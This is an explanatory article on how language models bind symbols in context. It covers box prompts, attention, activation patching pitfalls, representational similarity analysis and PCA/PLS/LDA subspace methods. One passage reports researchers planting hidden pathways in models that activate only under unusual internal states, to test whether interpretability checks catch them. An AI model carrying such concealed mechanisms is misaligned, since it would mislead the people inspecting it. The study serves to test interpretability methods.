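# How large language models represent and process symbols in context: activation patching and latent subspace analysis

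## Symbols, binding and the parts of a transformer

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Many of its predictions rest on associations learned in training, as when "Paris" follows "The capital of France is". Other prompts state facts that hold only within the prompt, so the model has to get them from there. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks, study such prompts with two main families of methods. Activation patching replaces an internal state in one run of the model with the state from another run, to see whether the output changes to match. Latent subspace analysis looks for the few directions, among the thousands in which an internal state can vary, that carry a particular piece of information.

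### The box prompt

Much of this work uses prompts about boxes. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) uses one that begins "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M", continues with "the map is in Box H", and ends with "Box Z contains the". To answer "coffee", the model must store which object is in which box. At the end of the prompt, it must identify Z as the box in question and retrieve the object paired with it. The model can't learn these pairs in training and has to get them from the prompt, because they are arbitrary and the coffee could just as well be in Box M.

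Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, adapted the task from an earlier dataset by Kim and Schuster, in which the context read "Box F contains the apple". A model can solve that version by finding the longest earlier stretch of text identical to the question and copying what came next. To prevent this, they put the object first ("The apple is in Box F"), so that the context and question no longer match word for word. Each prompt has seven boxes labelled with random letters, so chance is about 14%. LLaMA-7B, a small open model from 2023, performed well above chance but far from perfectly, getting 66% right over 500 prompts. Two versions of it with further training on arithmetic got 82%.

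The objects in these prompts never move. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) treats binding as the representation and use of static states, a prerequisite for following objects as they change places. The prompt format is also unusual. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) instead tested models on natural narratives, using a measure more sensitive than asking the model to generate an answer, and reports human-level tracking at 410 million parameters. A wrong answer about Box Z is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot bind at all.

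### Symbols, roles and constituents

A symbol, such as "Z" in the box prompt, is a token whose meaning comes from its relations to other tokens in the prompt, regardless of what it meant in training. Binding links two such items within a single prompt. In the box prompt, it links an entity (Box Z) to its attribute (the coffee). A programmer would call Z a variable and the coffee its value. Cognitive scientists more often speak of a role (a position in a structure) and a filler (the item that occupies it). In "cats chase dogs", "cats" fills the role of subject and "dogs" the role of object.

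Two entities can be mentioned close together without being bound. Dai and colleagues contrast their prompt with one in which the coffee and Box Z "are scattered around". The same words appear in the same order, but the coffee is not in any box.

Smolensky points out in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* that the same string can be divided into roles in several ways. The vowel in "week" can fill the role of "second sound" or "sound between w and k". Likewise, the coffee is both the content of Box Z and the first object in the prompt. A model could answer ordinary box prompts correctly by tracking either role, so correct answers don't show which one it tracks.

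Sometimes several words fill a role together. In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) give a model one example of an English passive sentence turned into a logical formula, then the new sentence "my big dog was chased by a small black cat". The right continuation is "chased (a small black cat, my big dog)", so the four words "a small black cat" have to move as a block. A group of neighbouring symbols that acts as one unit is called a constituent. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn insist on a strict reading of the term, in which "Mary" is a constituent of "John loves Mary" because it is literally a part of that expression and has a meaning itself. Having a handle may be part of the concept of a cup, but it is not a constituent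 of "cup".

Researchers often go further than random box labels and remove all familiar meaning from the prompt. Suppose an example maps "twice x" to "x x", and the model then has to answer "twice a". It may produce "a a" by following the pattern, or because it knows the English word "twice". To prevent the model from getting the answer from a memorised association, Smolensky and colleagues propose replacing "twice" with a made-up string such as "GBq3", or with "thrice", where "a a" is still correct but contradicts the English meaning.

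### Why adding up words loses the order

A neural network represents everything as vectors, which are lists of numbers. The simplest way to represent several words at once is to add their vectors. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which "dogs" is [2.0, −0.3] and "jump" is [0.6, 1.8], so "dogs jump" is [2.6, 1.5]. This works as long as it only matters which words are present. But if "cats" is [1.5, 0.4] and "chase" is [0.2, 1.0], then "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" both add up to [3.7, 1.1], because addition ignores order. The same happens with 4 − 7 and 7 − 4, and with the boxes, where swapping the coffee and the stone changes the answer but not the summed vector. Cognitive scientists call this general difficulty the binding problem.

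The two sentences would get different sums if every pairing had its own vector, with unrelated vectors for cats-as-subject and cats-as-object. But the number of vectors grows as the number of items times the number of positions, as Smolensky noted for networks with one unit per pairing. Dai and colleagues also built prompts about people selling things, using 224 objects and 523 names, and a separate vector for each possible pair would require 117,152 vectors. Because the vectors are unrelated, nothing a network learned about coffee with Alex would carry over to coffee with John.

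Fodor and Pylyshyn also objected that tagging features with roles can give two different beliefs the same representation. The belief that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally becomes the set John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, hates, Sally-patient. The belief that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary yields the same set, because "Mary-patient" doesn't specify whether Mary is loved or hated. Finer tags (Mary as the one whom John loves) would repair this case, but Fodor and Pylyshyn estimated that such tags would require about as many basic features as a language has sentences.

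Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded in 1988 that the mind is not a neural network at the level where thinking happens. In a "classical" system, expressions have parts, and operations apply to them by their form. For example, the system can derive P from any expression of the form "P and Q", whatever P and Q are. They held that the networks of the time had only nodes that excite or inhibit other nodes. Such a network could run a classical system, but only as its hardware. Gary Marcus made a related argument in 2001. Smolensky had by then taken the opposite position, that vectors can carry bindings. His tensor product representation multiplies each filler's vector by its role's vector and adds up the products. He showed that networks could hold structure this way, but his argument leaves open whether a network trained on text learns to do so.

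Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, argue that current networks produce the behaviours that people once took as evidence of symbols in the mind, such as combining familiar parts in new ways. They concede that small changes of wording can still cause a model to make mistakes. If they are right, behaviour alone can no longer show whether a system uses symbols, and researchers have to examine its mechanism.

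### What a transformer does with a prompt

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a separate vector at each token position, called the residual stream, rather than combining the prompt into a single sum. Each vector starts as an encoding of the token at its position. At every position, each layer in turn reads the vector, computes an update and adds it to that vector. Llama-2-7B, the main model in Dai and colleagues' experiments, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector. Because layers add to the stream, later layers can use what an earlier layer added unless a layer in between has cancelled it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary.

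Each layer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP) and attention heads. The MLP works on each position separately, while attention heads bring information from earlier positions to the current one. So in the box prompt, only attention heads can carry information about the coffee to the last "the", where the model makes its prediction.

An attention head works in steps. At the current position it multiplies the residual stream by a learned matrix, which gives a short vector called the query. At every position up to and including the current one, two further matrices produce a key and a value. The head compares its query with each key by taking their dot product (multiply the numbers pairwise and add them up), and turns the results into weights that sum to one. It then averages the values with those weights and adds the average, after one more matrix, to the residual stream at the current position.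 For current position i and readable positions j:

weight(i, j) = softmax over j of (query(i) · key(j) / √d)

output(i) = W × the sum over j of weight(i, j) × value(j)

Here d is the length of the query, W is the last matrix, and softmax makes the weights positive and makes them sum to one. The match between query and key determines where the head reads, and the value determines what it copies. Since different matrices produce keys and values, a head can find a position by one piece of information and copy another from it.

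*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares the residual stream to an addressable memory, using induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, as an example. In "the cat sat on the mat. The cat", a head in an early layer writes into each position which token came just before it, so the position of "sat" also records that the previous token was "cat". At the second "cat", a head in a later layer sends out a query that matches positions whose previous token was "cat". It finds "sat", copies it, and raises its score as the next token. Because the two heads would do the same for any repeated pair of tokens, the paper likens the place that holds the previous token to a variable in a program, where one head stores a value and another fetches it.

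This circuit alone cannot solve the box prompt. The last token is "the", which appeared earlier before "coffee", "stone" and "map", so a search for what followed it returns all three objects. A search for what followed "Box Z" returns a comma. The model has to use the binding between Z and the coffee, so it must have some way to mark which entity goes with which attribute.

### Subspaces and projections

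The residual stream at the position of "Z" is a single vector that may hold the letter itself, its place in the sentence, the token before it and whatever marks its partner. A subspace consists of a small set of directions in the vector space and all their combinations. The projection of a vector onto a subspace is the part of the vector that lies in that subspace.

Projection can be pictured in two dimensions. McCoy and colleagues encode pairs of letters with A as 1, B as 2 and C as 3, so CB is the point [3, 2]. The horizontal axis stands for the role "first letter" and the vertical axis for "second letter". Projecting the point onto the horizontal axis, by drawing a line straight down to it, gives 3, so the first letter is C.

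The same code still works if the axes are rotated, for example so that the first-letter direction is [0.6, 0.8] and the second-letter direction is [−0.8, 0.6]. CB is then three steps along the first direction and two along the second, which gives [0.2, 3.6]. Neither coordinate corresponds to a letter on its own, but both letters can still be recovered. The dot product of [0.2, 3.6] with [0.6, 0.8] is 3, so the first letter is C. The projection onto that direction is [1.8, 2.4], and the remainder, [−1.6, 1.2], encodes the second letter. Replacing the three steps along the first direction with one and keeping the remainder changes only the first letter, and moves the point to [−1.0, 2.0], the code for AB.

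In a real model, the vector has thousands of numbers, and nobody knows the directions beforehand. If the columns of a matrix B are perpendicular unit vectors, the projection of a state x onto the subspace they span is BBᵀx, and the rest of the state is x − BBᵀx. When the directions for two roles are not perpendicular, the projection onto one direction also picks up part of the other role, and changing the state along that direction can disturb both.

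## Activation patching: finding where a binding is stored and used

A researcher has to know which vectors to search before looking for the directions that carry a binding. Llama-2-7B produces 1,600 residual-stream vectors for a fifty-token box prompt, one for each layer and token position. Researchers use activation patching to narrow these down experimentally.

### Three runs of the model

Take a box prompt with the coffee in Box Z and the stone in Box M, ending "Box Z contains the". This is the original prompt, and the right answer is "coffee". The counterfactual prompt is identical except that it ends "Box M contains the", so the right answer is "stone". The experiment then takes three runs:

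1. Run the model on the original prompt and record its output.
2. Run it on the counterfactual prompt and save its internal states.
3. Run it on the original prompt again, but overwrite the state at one chosen site with the state saved from the counterfactual run. The later layers compute from the altered state.

If the patched run gives "stone", the state at that site carries enough of the difference between the two prompts to change the answer. The researcher repeats the patched run at other sites to map where this happens. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such methods for non-experts, notes that research experiments usually sweep over layers, positions and many prompt pairs. The two prompts need the same number of tokens, so that each position in one has a counterpart in the other.

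A cruder method, ablation, sets a state to zero or to its average over many prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains why patching is usually better, using the prompt "The Colosseum is in". The model's states encode that the prompt is in English, that it concerns a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Zeroing a state removes all of these facts, whereas a patch from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark and leaves the other facts unchanged.

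### Choosing the site

The coarsest site to patch is the whole residual stream at one layer and one position. For the two box prompts, two results are known in advance. Patching the vector at the label in the question before the first layer is equivalent to typing M instead of Z, so the answer switches completely. Patching the vector at the final "the" after the last layer also switches the answer completely, because the model computes its output from that vector. In between, attention heads have to move the information from the label to the final position, and the layers where the patching effect shifts from one position to the other show where they do this.

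A finer patch replaces only what one attention head or MLP adds to the residual stream. Heimersheim and Nanda advise patching the residual stream first and single components afterwards.

Some researchers patch several neighbouring layers together because the effect of a single layer can be small. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared this with patching each layer separately and adding up the effects. In GPT-2 XL, an older model with about 1.5 billion parameters, patching layers together gave peaks 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as adding up the separate effects. The layers may do something together that none does alone, so a peak measures the effect of the whole group and can't be attributed to the middle layer alone.

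### Measuring the effect

A patch often moves the model only partway from one answer to the other, so researchers usually measure its effect by the logit difference, here the logit of "coffee" minus the logit of "stone".

Zhang and Nanda use patching to repair an answer. They call the prompt whose answer they want to explain "clean" and its altered partner "corrupted", and they copy clean states into the corrupted run. In the box example, this means putting states from the Box Z run into the Box M run to see whether "coffee" comes back. They put the result on a common scale:

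score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is the logit difference in that run. Suppose it is 4.0 in the clean run, −2.0 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the patched run. The score is then 4.5 / 6.0 = 0.75, so the patch restored three quarters of the difference. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 means it restored the answer completely.

The logit difference doesn't change when a component raises the logits of all the objects equally, and such a component doesn't help the model identify which object is in Box Z. The measure also suits transformers because each component adds a roughly fixed amount to the logits. The effect of that amount on a probability depends on the starting probability. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 or by 40 percentage points.

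Measuring a patch's effect by probability can also miss components that push against the right answer. Zhang and Nanda show this with sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where GPT-2 small should answer "Mary". Earlier work had found two attention heads that lower the score of the right name. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary", the probability of answering "Mary" fell to 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, which here meant a drop of 0.027. Patching one of the two heads lowered the probability by only 0.022, so they missed it with this measure, but they detected it when they used the logit difference.

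The logit difference can also give a positive score to a patch that restores nothing. In the invented example, a patch that damaged the model until it preferred neither object would bring the difference to 0, for a score of 2.0 / 6.0 = 0.33. Checking the two logits separately exposes this problem. Accuracy, the simplest measure, misses any component whose contribution is too small to change the model's answer. It is more useful at the end of a study, for checking that a proposed mechanism produces correct answers.

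### Restoring an answer and breaking it

Patching clean states into a corrupted run tests whether a site is sufficient to restore the answer, while patching corrupted states into a clean run tests whether the site is necessary to keep it. Heimersheim and Nanda call these denoising and noising, and use two small circuits to show that they can give different results.

Suppose component C produces the right answer only if both A and B have the right input. Restoring either one alone does nothing because the other is still corrupted, but corrupting either one makes the answer wrong. If C instead needs only one of them, restoring either is enough, but corrupting just one has no effect because the other is still intact. A researcher who patches in only one direction can therefore miss both A and B.

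Bindings may well involve circuits that work only when both components are intact. If a model stores a binding as matching marks on the coffee and on Box Z, restoring only one mark leaves the pair mismatched.

Restoring a component also restores the results of earlier components that fed into it. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, restoring the neuron alone recovers "Prize", because the model computed the neuron's saved value from both clean words. Restoring only the head does not, because the neuron still lacks "Peace". Corrupting any of these parts breaks the answer. The restoring test therefore finds where the model has already combined the information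 it needs, while the corrupting test also finds the earlier steps.

A researcher can test a proposed circuit by corrupting everything outside it at once and checking that the model still gives the same answer. Passing this test doesn't prove that the circuit is the smallest one that works.

### The prompt pair decides what the patch locates

The two box prompts above differ only in which box the question names, so patching between them shows where the model holds the question but little about where it stored the boxes' contents. Similarly, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest pairing the Colosseum prompt with an Italian version to find where the model holds the language. Patching between prompts that end "in the city of" and "in the country of" shows where it determines which attribute to recall.

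Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used this dependence to separate an abstract variable from the token that fills it. They gave Llama3-70B two examples of a pattern made of random tokens and had it complete a third. In the pattern ABA the last token repeats the first, and in ABB it repeats the second. The model completed 95% of the prompts correctly.

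The table shows their two kinds of prompt pair with invented words. In both, the model runs on the same ABA prompt, whose right answer is "road", and receives a state from a second prompt.

| What differs | Prompt that receives the state | Prompt that supplies the state | Answer if the state carries the variable | Answer if it carries the literal token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same tokens, different roles | lamp tree lamp; fish door fish; road milk | tree lamp lamp; door fish fish; milk road | milk | road |
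| Same rule, different tokens | lamp tree lamp; fish door fish; road milk | lamp tree lamp; fish door fish; milk road | road | milk |

In the top row, the supplying prompt follows ABB and its correct answer is also "road", so a state that carried only the word "road" would not change the answer. But if the state carries the instruction "repeat the second item", the model will apply it to "road milk" and answer "milk". Neither prompt produces that answer without the patch, so the model can't have copied it from the other run.

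In the bottom row, both prompts follow ABA and differ only in the order of the last two words. The instruction "repeat the first item" is the same in both, so patching in a state that carries it leaves the answer as "road", while patching in a state that carries the literal token changes the answer to "milk".

The test can also start from an ABB prompt, such as "tree lamp lamp; door fish fish; milk road", whose answer is "road". Patching in an abstract state from the ABA prompt should make the model repeat the first item, "milk". If the state instead comes from another ABB prompt, one ending "road milk", the patch should produce "milk" only if the state carries the token. Yang and colleagues measured how much each patch raised the logit of the expected answer relative to that of the original answer, and averaged the results over ABA and ABB. They used only 20 prompts, all of which the model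 had answered correctly.

The patch position also matters. When the roles differ between the prompts, the third item of each example is still the same token in both ("lamp", then "fish"), so any difference between the states there must come from the token's relation to the words before it. The first and second items are different tokens in the two prompts, so a patch there would mix information about the token's identity with information about its relation to earlier words.

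Even this pair can't distinguish a state meaning "same as the first item" from one meaning "same as the item two places back", because both descriptions are always true together in these patterns. The box prompt has a similar problem. Swapping the coffee and the stone changes which object is in Box Z, but also which object comes first. Swapping the labels instead keeps the objects in place but changes the order of the boxes. With two boxes in this format, any change to the pairing also changes one order or the other. Moving the whole clauses, so that "the stone is in Box M" comes before "the coffee is in Box Z", changes both orders and keeps the pairing. Comparing patches from these different prompts can show whether the model uses the pairing, the order of the objects, or the order of the boxes.

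Zhang and Nanda found that such choices have large effects. When they changed the second "John" in the sentences about John and Mary, patching single heads found at most one of the three heads known to copy the right name to the output. When they changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead, almost every variant of the method found all three. They advise corrupting different tokens in turn where the task allows it.

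### Following a route: path patching and attention knockout

Ordinary patching changes a component's output for every later component that reads it, while path patching changes it for only one. This is possible because a component's input is a sum of earlier outputs, so a researcher can replace one term in the sum for a single component. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes this as extending patching to the connections between components. Heimersheim and Nanda use it to separate two arrangements of components A and B that look alike under ordinary patching. In the first, A affects the output only through B. In the second, A affects the output directly, and B reads from A and strengthens or weakens the signal. Patching the direct path from A to the output has an effect only in the second arrangement.

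Attention knockout blocks the direct route between two token positions. Before an attention head's softmax, the researcher sets the score from the current position to an earlier one to minus infinity, which makes that attention weight zero. In the box prompt, this could stop the final "the" from reading the position of "coffee". If the model still answers correctly, the direct route wasn't necessary, though the information may have travelled through a position in between. The block usually has to cover several heads and layers, because any head left unblocked can carry the same information. Knockout shows only whether the model needs the route, not what information the route carries. It also disturbs the rest of the head's computation, because the remaining weights still sum to one, so the other positions get more weight.

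### Backup components and unnatural states

When researchers remove a head in GPT-2 small that copies the right name to the output, a backup head that normally does little partly compensates. A normally important head can therefore appear dispensable. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect. The remaining 30% was usually still visible, but a smaller contribution might be missed. Restoring states as well as corrupting them, and corrupting several components together, can help detect such contributions.

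A patch can also put the model into a state it would never reach by itself. Zhang and Nanda compared two ways to corrupt a prompt, swapping a word for a similar one and adding random noise to the word's vector. In GPT-2 small, the heads that copy the right name normally gave it 0.58 of their attention. After a word swap, they attended to the other name in the same way, as they should. After noise, they divided their attention between the two names, giving them 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring a group of earlier heads brought the logit difference back to 1.04 times its clean value after a swap, but only 0.49 times after noise. The noise had damaged the mechanism as well as removing the information, and Zhang and Nanda recommend word swaps where possible.

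Word swaps don't remove the problem entirely. A whole vector taken from a natural prompt is a state the model produces, but it may never occur alongside the other states of the run that receives it. Replacing only part of a vector is riskier. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a simple example where all natural states lie within a circle of radius r. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the circle. They also found that three common methods of altering language models' states moved those states away from their natural range.

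Such a state does no harm if its unusual part doesn't affect the later layers. For example, if a weight matrix W maps a change v to zero, then W(h + v) = Wh, and the next computation is unchanged. The state becomes a problem if it activates a pathway that normal prompts never use and that pathway happens to produce the expected answer.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether researchers could detect this. They added hidden pathways to four language models of up to about 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on every prompt in the test set, but could switch on when a patch put the model into an unusual state. Liu and Chen repeated each patch with the pathways turned off to identify which successes depended on them.

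Liu and Chen found that a patched state's distance from natural states is a poor guide to whether the patch worked through a hidden pathway. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", distance to the nearest natural state did worse than chance in all four models, because successes through a hidden pathway tended to lie closer to the natural states. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, uses a measure that allows for how much natural states vary in each direction, but this measure gave inconsistent results across models and tasks. The library flags distant states and treats them as suspect if the patch also has a large effect, although a patch that acts on the real mechanism should have a large effect too.

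Liu and Chen had more success looking at what happened after the patch. Their test forces later neurons back into the range they have in natural runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the preference for that answer disappears. It worked well when the hidden pathway drove individual neurons outside their range, but much less reliably when only the combination of their values was unusual.

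Their results for unmodified models are more reassuring. In GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their natural range. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where the figure was about 30% on one grammar task when the researchers patched a learned part of the vector and deliberately excluded the parts most likely to hold the real signal. Ordinary patching with well-matched prompts therefore seems fairly safe from this problem, although the test only checked neurons one at a time.

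### Information that patching does not pick out

A site may hold information even if patching it has no effect. The model may not use that information, or may use it only together with something else. Researchers can look for such information with representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience that compares states without changing them. RSA measures how similar a component's outputs are for every pair of prompts, then checks whether pairs that share a property, such as the same underlying relation, have the most similar outputs.

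Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025) applied both methods to the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*. They gave the models examples of a relation, such as "hot" to "cold" for antonyms, and had them complete another. They presented the same relation in open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions.

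The patching experiment used prompts corrupted by mismatching the words (for example, "house" to "cold"), then restored one attention head at a time. Adding up the outputs of the heads with the largest effects gives a function vector, which can make a model carry out the task. These vectors depended heavily on the prompt format. Vectors from all the multiple-choice prompts clustered together, whether the prompts concerned antonyms or categories, and were well apart from those for open-ended prompts about the same relations. When the patched states were drawn from all three formats, 89% of the top 100 heads stayed the same.

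RSA picked out other heads. The researchers added up the outputs of the three heads that best grouped prompts by relation and called the sum a concept vector. Concept vectors for the same relation had an average similarity of 0.8 across languages and 0.7 between open-ended and multiple-choice questions. The vectors sometimes reflected the right relation even when the model gave a wrong answer.

*Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026), by the same researchers, extended the comparison to four models and seven relations. In each model, the two methods' top 20 heads had at most four in common. In Llama 3.1 70B, patching states from one format into another again found some of the function-vector heads but none of the top five concept-vector heads, even though this kind of patching might be expected to favour heads with a format-independent code.

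Adding the vectors to the model's states shows what each one carries. The researchers used a prompt that mixed antonyms with French translations and ended with "salty". A function vector from English antonym prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. A function vector from French prompts favoured the beginnings of French words, and one from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. Concept vectors from all three sources raised the probability of "sweet", by 35 to 54 points.

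So concept vectors can affect the output even though patching didn't select the heads they come from. The 2025 study's explanation is that patching overlooks the more abstract information, but the kind of patching it used may partly explain the result. Both studies restored single heads in prompts where the relation was no longer present, and concept vectors had little effect without the relation in the prompt. A head that only strengthens a relation already present would score close to zero in that test. Corrupting the same heads in clean prompts would test more fairly whether the model needs them. Both studies also measured the change in probability, which Zhang and Nanda advise against.

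RSA can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. The choice of prompts can also distort its results, and *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) describes one such confound. A low score doesn't prove that the information is absent, either. For the relations "previous" and "next", the 2025 study found no head that scored above 0.16, compared with up to 0.75 for relations between word meanings. Yet the larger model got 98% right on familiar lists such as weekdays. It may have separate methods for different lists, or a shared code that comparing vector directions can't detect.

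Patching and RSA agreed better in Yang and colleagues' experiments with ABA and ABB. In the heads identified by patching as carrying the abstract variable, RSA showed that outputs were grouped mainly by variable, with some trace of the literal tokens. But they applied RSA only to heads selected by patching, so they could not have found abstract heads that patching missed. One group of their heads also largely overlapped with the heads that produce function vectors (the two scores had a correlation of 0.82). Opiełka and colleagues found that function vectors change with the prompt format, so a variable located in one format may be encoded differently in another.

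## Finding the subspace that marks a role: PCA, PLS and linear discriminant analysis

Patching a whole residual-stream vector transfers all the information it holds, including which word it represents. To find the part that carries a role, a researcher collects vectors from one layer over many prompts and labels each with the role its token fills. These might be vectors for the nouns in several hundred sentences, labeled "subject" or "object". The researcher looks for directions along which the two groups differ, regardless of which nouns they contain.

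Below, x is one of these vectors minus the overall mean, and w is a direction. The dot product w · x is the coordinate of x along w.

### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) ignores the labels. Its first component is the direction of unit length along which the coordinates have the largest variance:

maximise wᵀΣw, subject to wᵀw = 1

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, the average of xxᵀ over all the vectors. The solution is an eigenvector of Σ, a direction that Σ stretches without turning (Σw = λw). The eigenvalue λ is the variance along that direction, so the first component is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. Each later component is the direction with the most variance among those perpendicular to all the earlier components.

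A few components often cover much of the variation. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) examines six models, in which 30 components accounted for 40–90% of the variability in residual-stream vectors of around 5,000 numbers. These percentages don't show what the components represent. PCA finds a role only if the role is among the largest sources of variation, which is most likely when the prompts hold nearly everything else fixed. Dai and colleagues applied PCA to the entities in their binding prompts, and the first component predicted almost perfectly whether an entity came first, second or third.

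### Partial least squares

Partial least squares (PLS) uses the labels. Each vector has a score y, such as 1 for a subject and 0 for an object, and the first PLS direction is the one whose coordinates have the largest covariance with y. The solution is a weighted sum of the vectors:

w ∝ the sum over i of (yᵢ − average y) xᵢ

With two roles, the first PLS direction is the mean of the subject vectors minus the mean of the object vectors. To find further directions, the researcher removes what the first one explains and repeats the calculation. Covariance depends on both how strongly a coordinate correlates with the role label y and how much the coordinate varies, so PLS still favours directions with large variance.

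*Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024) uses PLS to predict numeric properties of entities from a model's internal states, because PCA doesn't take the model's outputs into account when choosing components. PLS needed only a few components, while regression on PCA components needed more. Fit was measured by R², which is 1 minus the sum of squared prediction errors divided by the sum of squared deviations of y, the quantity being predicted, from its mean. Adding components always improves the fit to the data used to find them, so the number of components should be chosen using R² on new data.

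Dai and colleagues also ran PLS on their entities, and its first direction predicted the order about as well as PCA's did. The two methods agreed because order was also the largest source of variation.

### Linear discriminant analysis

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) compares the distance between the roles along a direction with the spread inside each role. Suppose there are C roles, which LDA calls classes. Class c has n(c) vectors with mean m(c), and m is the mean of all the vectors. LDA uses two matrices:

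within-class scatter: S_W = the sum over classes c, and over vectors x in c, of (x − m(c))(x − m(c))ᵀ

between-class scatter: S_B = the sum over classes c of n(c) (m(c) − m)(m(c) − m)ᵀ

S_W measures how much vectors with the same role differ from each other, and S_B measures how far the average vectors for the roles lie from the overall mean. LDA finds the direction that maximises

J(w) = wᵀS_B w / wᵀS_W w

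Setting the derivative of J to zero gives S_B w = λ S_W w. If S_W has an inverse, this becomes an ordinary eigenvalue problem, S_W⁻¹S_B w = λw. Each eigenvalue is the value of J along its eigenvector, so the best direction is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, and the next best is the one with the second largest.

LDA can find at most C − 1 useful directions for C classes, which can be roles or the slots of a phrase template. This is because the deviations of the class means from the overall mean, weighted by class size, sum to zero, so the last one follows from the others. Two roles therefore give a single direction, and three give a plane.

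With two classes, S_B w always points along the difference between the means, and the solution simplifies to

w ∝ S_W⁻¹(m(1) − m(2))

Leaving out S_W⁻¹ gives the difference-of-means direction, which is also the first PLS direction. Including S_W⁻¹ reduces the weight of directions in which vectors with the same role vary a lot.

### A worked example

In a simplified example, the state at each position has only two coordinates. The first depends on the word at that position and has a variance of 9. The second has a mean of +0.5 for subjects and −0.5 for objects, with a variance of 0.04 within each role. Each word appears as a subject as often as an object.

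The total variance of the second coordinate is 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29, so word identity accounts for 9 / 9.29, or 97%, of all the variance. PCA's first component is therefore the identity axis, where subjects and objects overlap completely, so keeping only that component discards the information about role.

For two classes, researchers often measure separation by the Fisher ratio, the squared distance between the means divided by the sum of the two variances. With classes of equal size this is twice J, so both rank directions in the same order. On the identity axis the ratio is 0 / (9 + 9) = 0. On the role axis it is 1 / (0.04 + 0.04) = 12.5, and LDA finds this axis. Each mean on the role axis is 2.5 standard deviations from zero. If the values follow a normal distribution, classifying states by the sign of the second coordinate misclassifies about 0.6% of them.

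The difference of means also finds the role axis here, but only because both roles contain the same words. If the researcher instead drew 18 random words for the subjects and another 18 for the objects, the two averages on the identity axis would typically differ by about 1 (3 × √(2/18)) by chance. A difference of 1 would make the difference of means [1, 1], halfway between the two axes. LDA divides the first number by 9 and the second by 0.04, which gives [0.11, 25], almost exactly the role axis.

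| Method | Angle from the role axis, same words in both roles | Angle from the role axis, words differing by chance |
|---|---|---|
| PCA, first component | 90° | 88° |
| Difference of means, or first PLS direction | 0° | 45° |
| LDA | 0° | 0.3° |

*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) states that, in general, the difference of means and LDA give the same direction if and only if the difference between the means is an eigenvector of S_W. In the example, [0, 1] is an eigenvector and [1, 1] is not.

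### Word identity and role in real models

Word identity takes up far more of the variance than role in real models too. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, examined 49 English nouns that each occur at least ten times as a subject and ten times as an object in a collection of 41,095 sentences. They used six models with between 125 million and 1.4 billion parameters. For each noun in each role, they averaged the hidden states and split the average into four parts:

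average(word, role) = μ + α(word) + β(role) + γ(word, role)

Here μ is the overall mean, α is what a word contributes in both roles, β is what a role contributes for all words, and γ is the interaction, which is whatever is specific to that word in that role.

A typical average covered only 15 to 19 occurrences, so it also contained noise from the surrounding sentences. To avoid counting this noise, they split the occurrences into two halves, estimated each part in each half, and took the dot product of the two estimates. Noise that differs between the halves cancels out on average.

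At the final layer, word identity accounted for 83–90% of the variation among these averages, role for 4–8% and the interaction for 5–9%. Identity therefore accounted for roughly 11 to 23 times as much variation as role, compared with 36 times in the invented example. Among individual hidden states, which also vary with the rest of the sentence, identity accounted for only 25–38% of the variation and role for only 1–3%.

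The two parts were also nearly perpendicular, as in the example. Less than 1% of the identity part lay along the role direction, so removing that direction would leave the identity part almost intact.

After Houghton and colleagues removed the shared role direction, classifiers trained separately for each noun could still distinguish subjects from objects 80% of the time in one model and 84% in another. So these models encode part of the difference between subject and object in a way that depends on the noun. LDA applied to all nouns at once finds the shared part but can miss the part specific to each noun.

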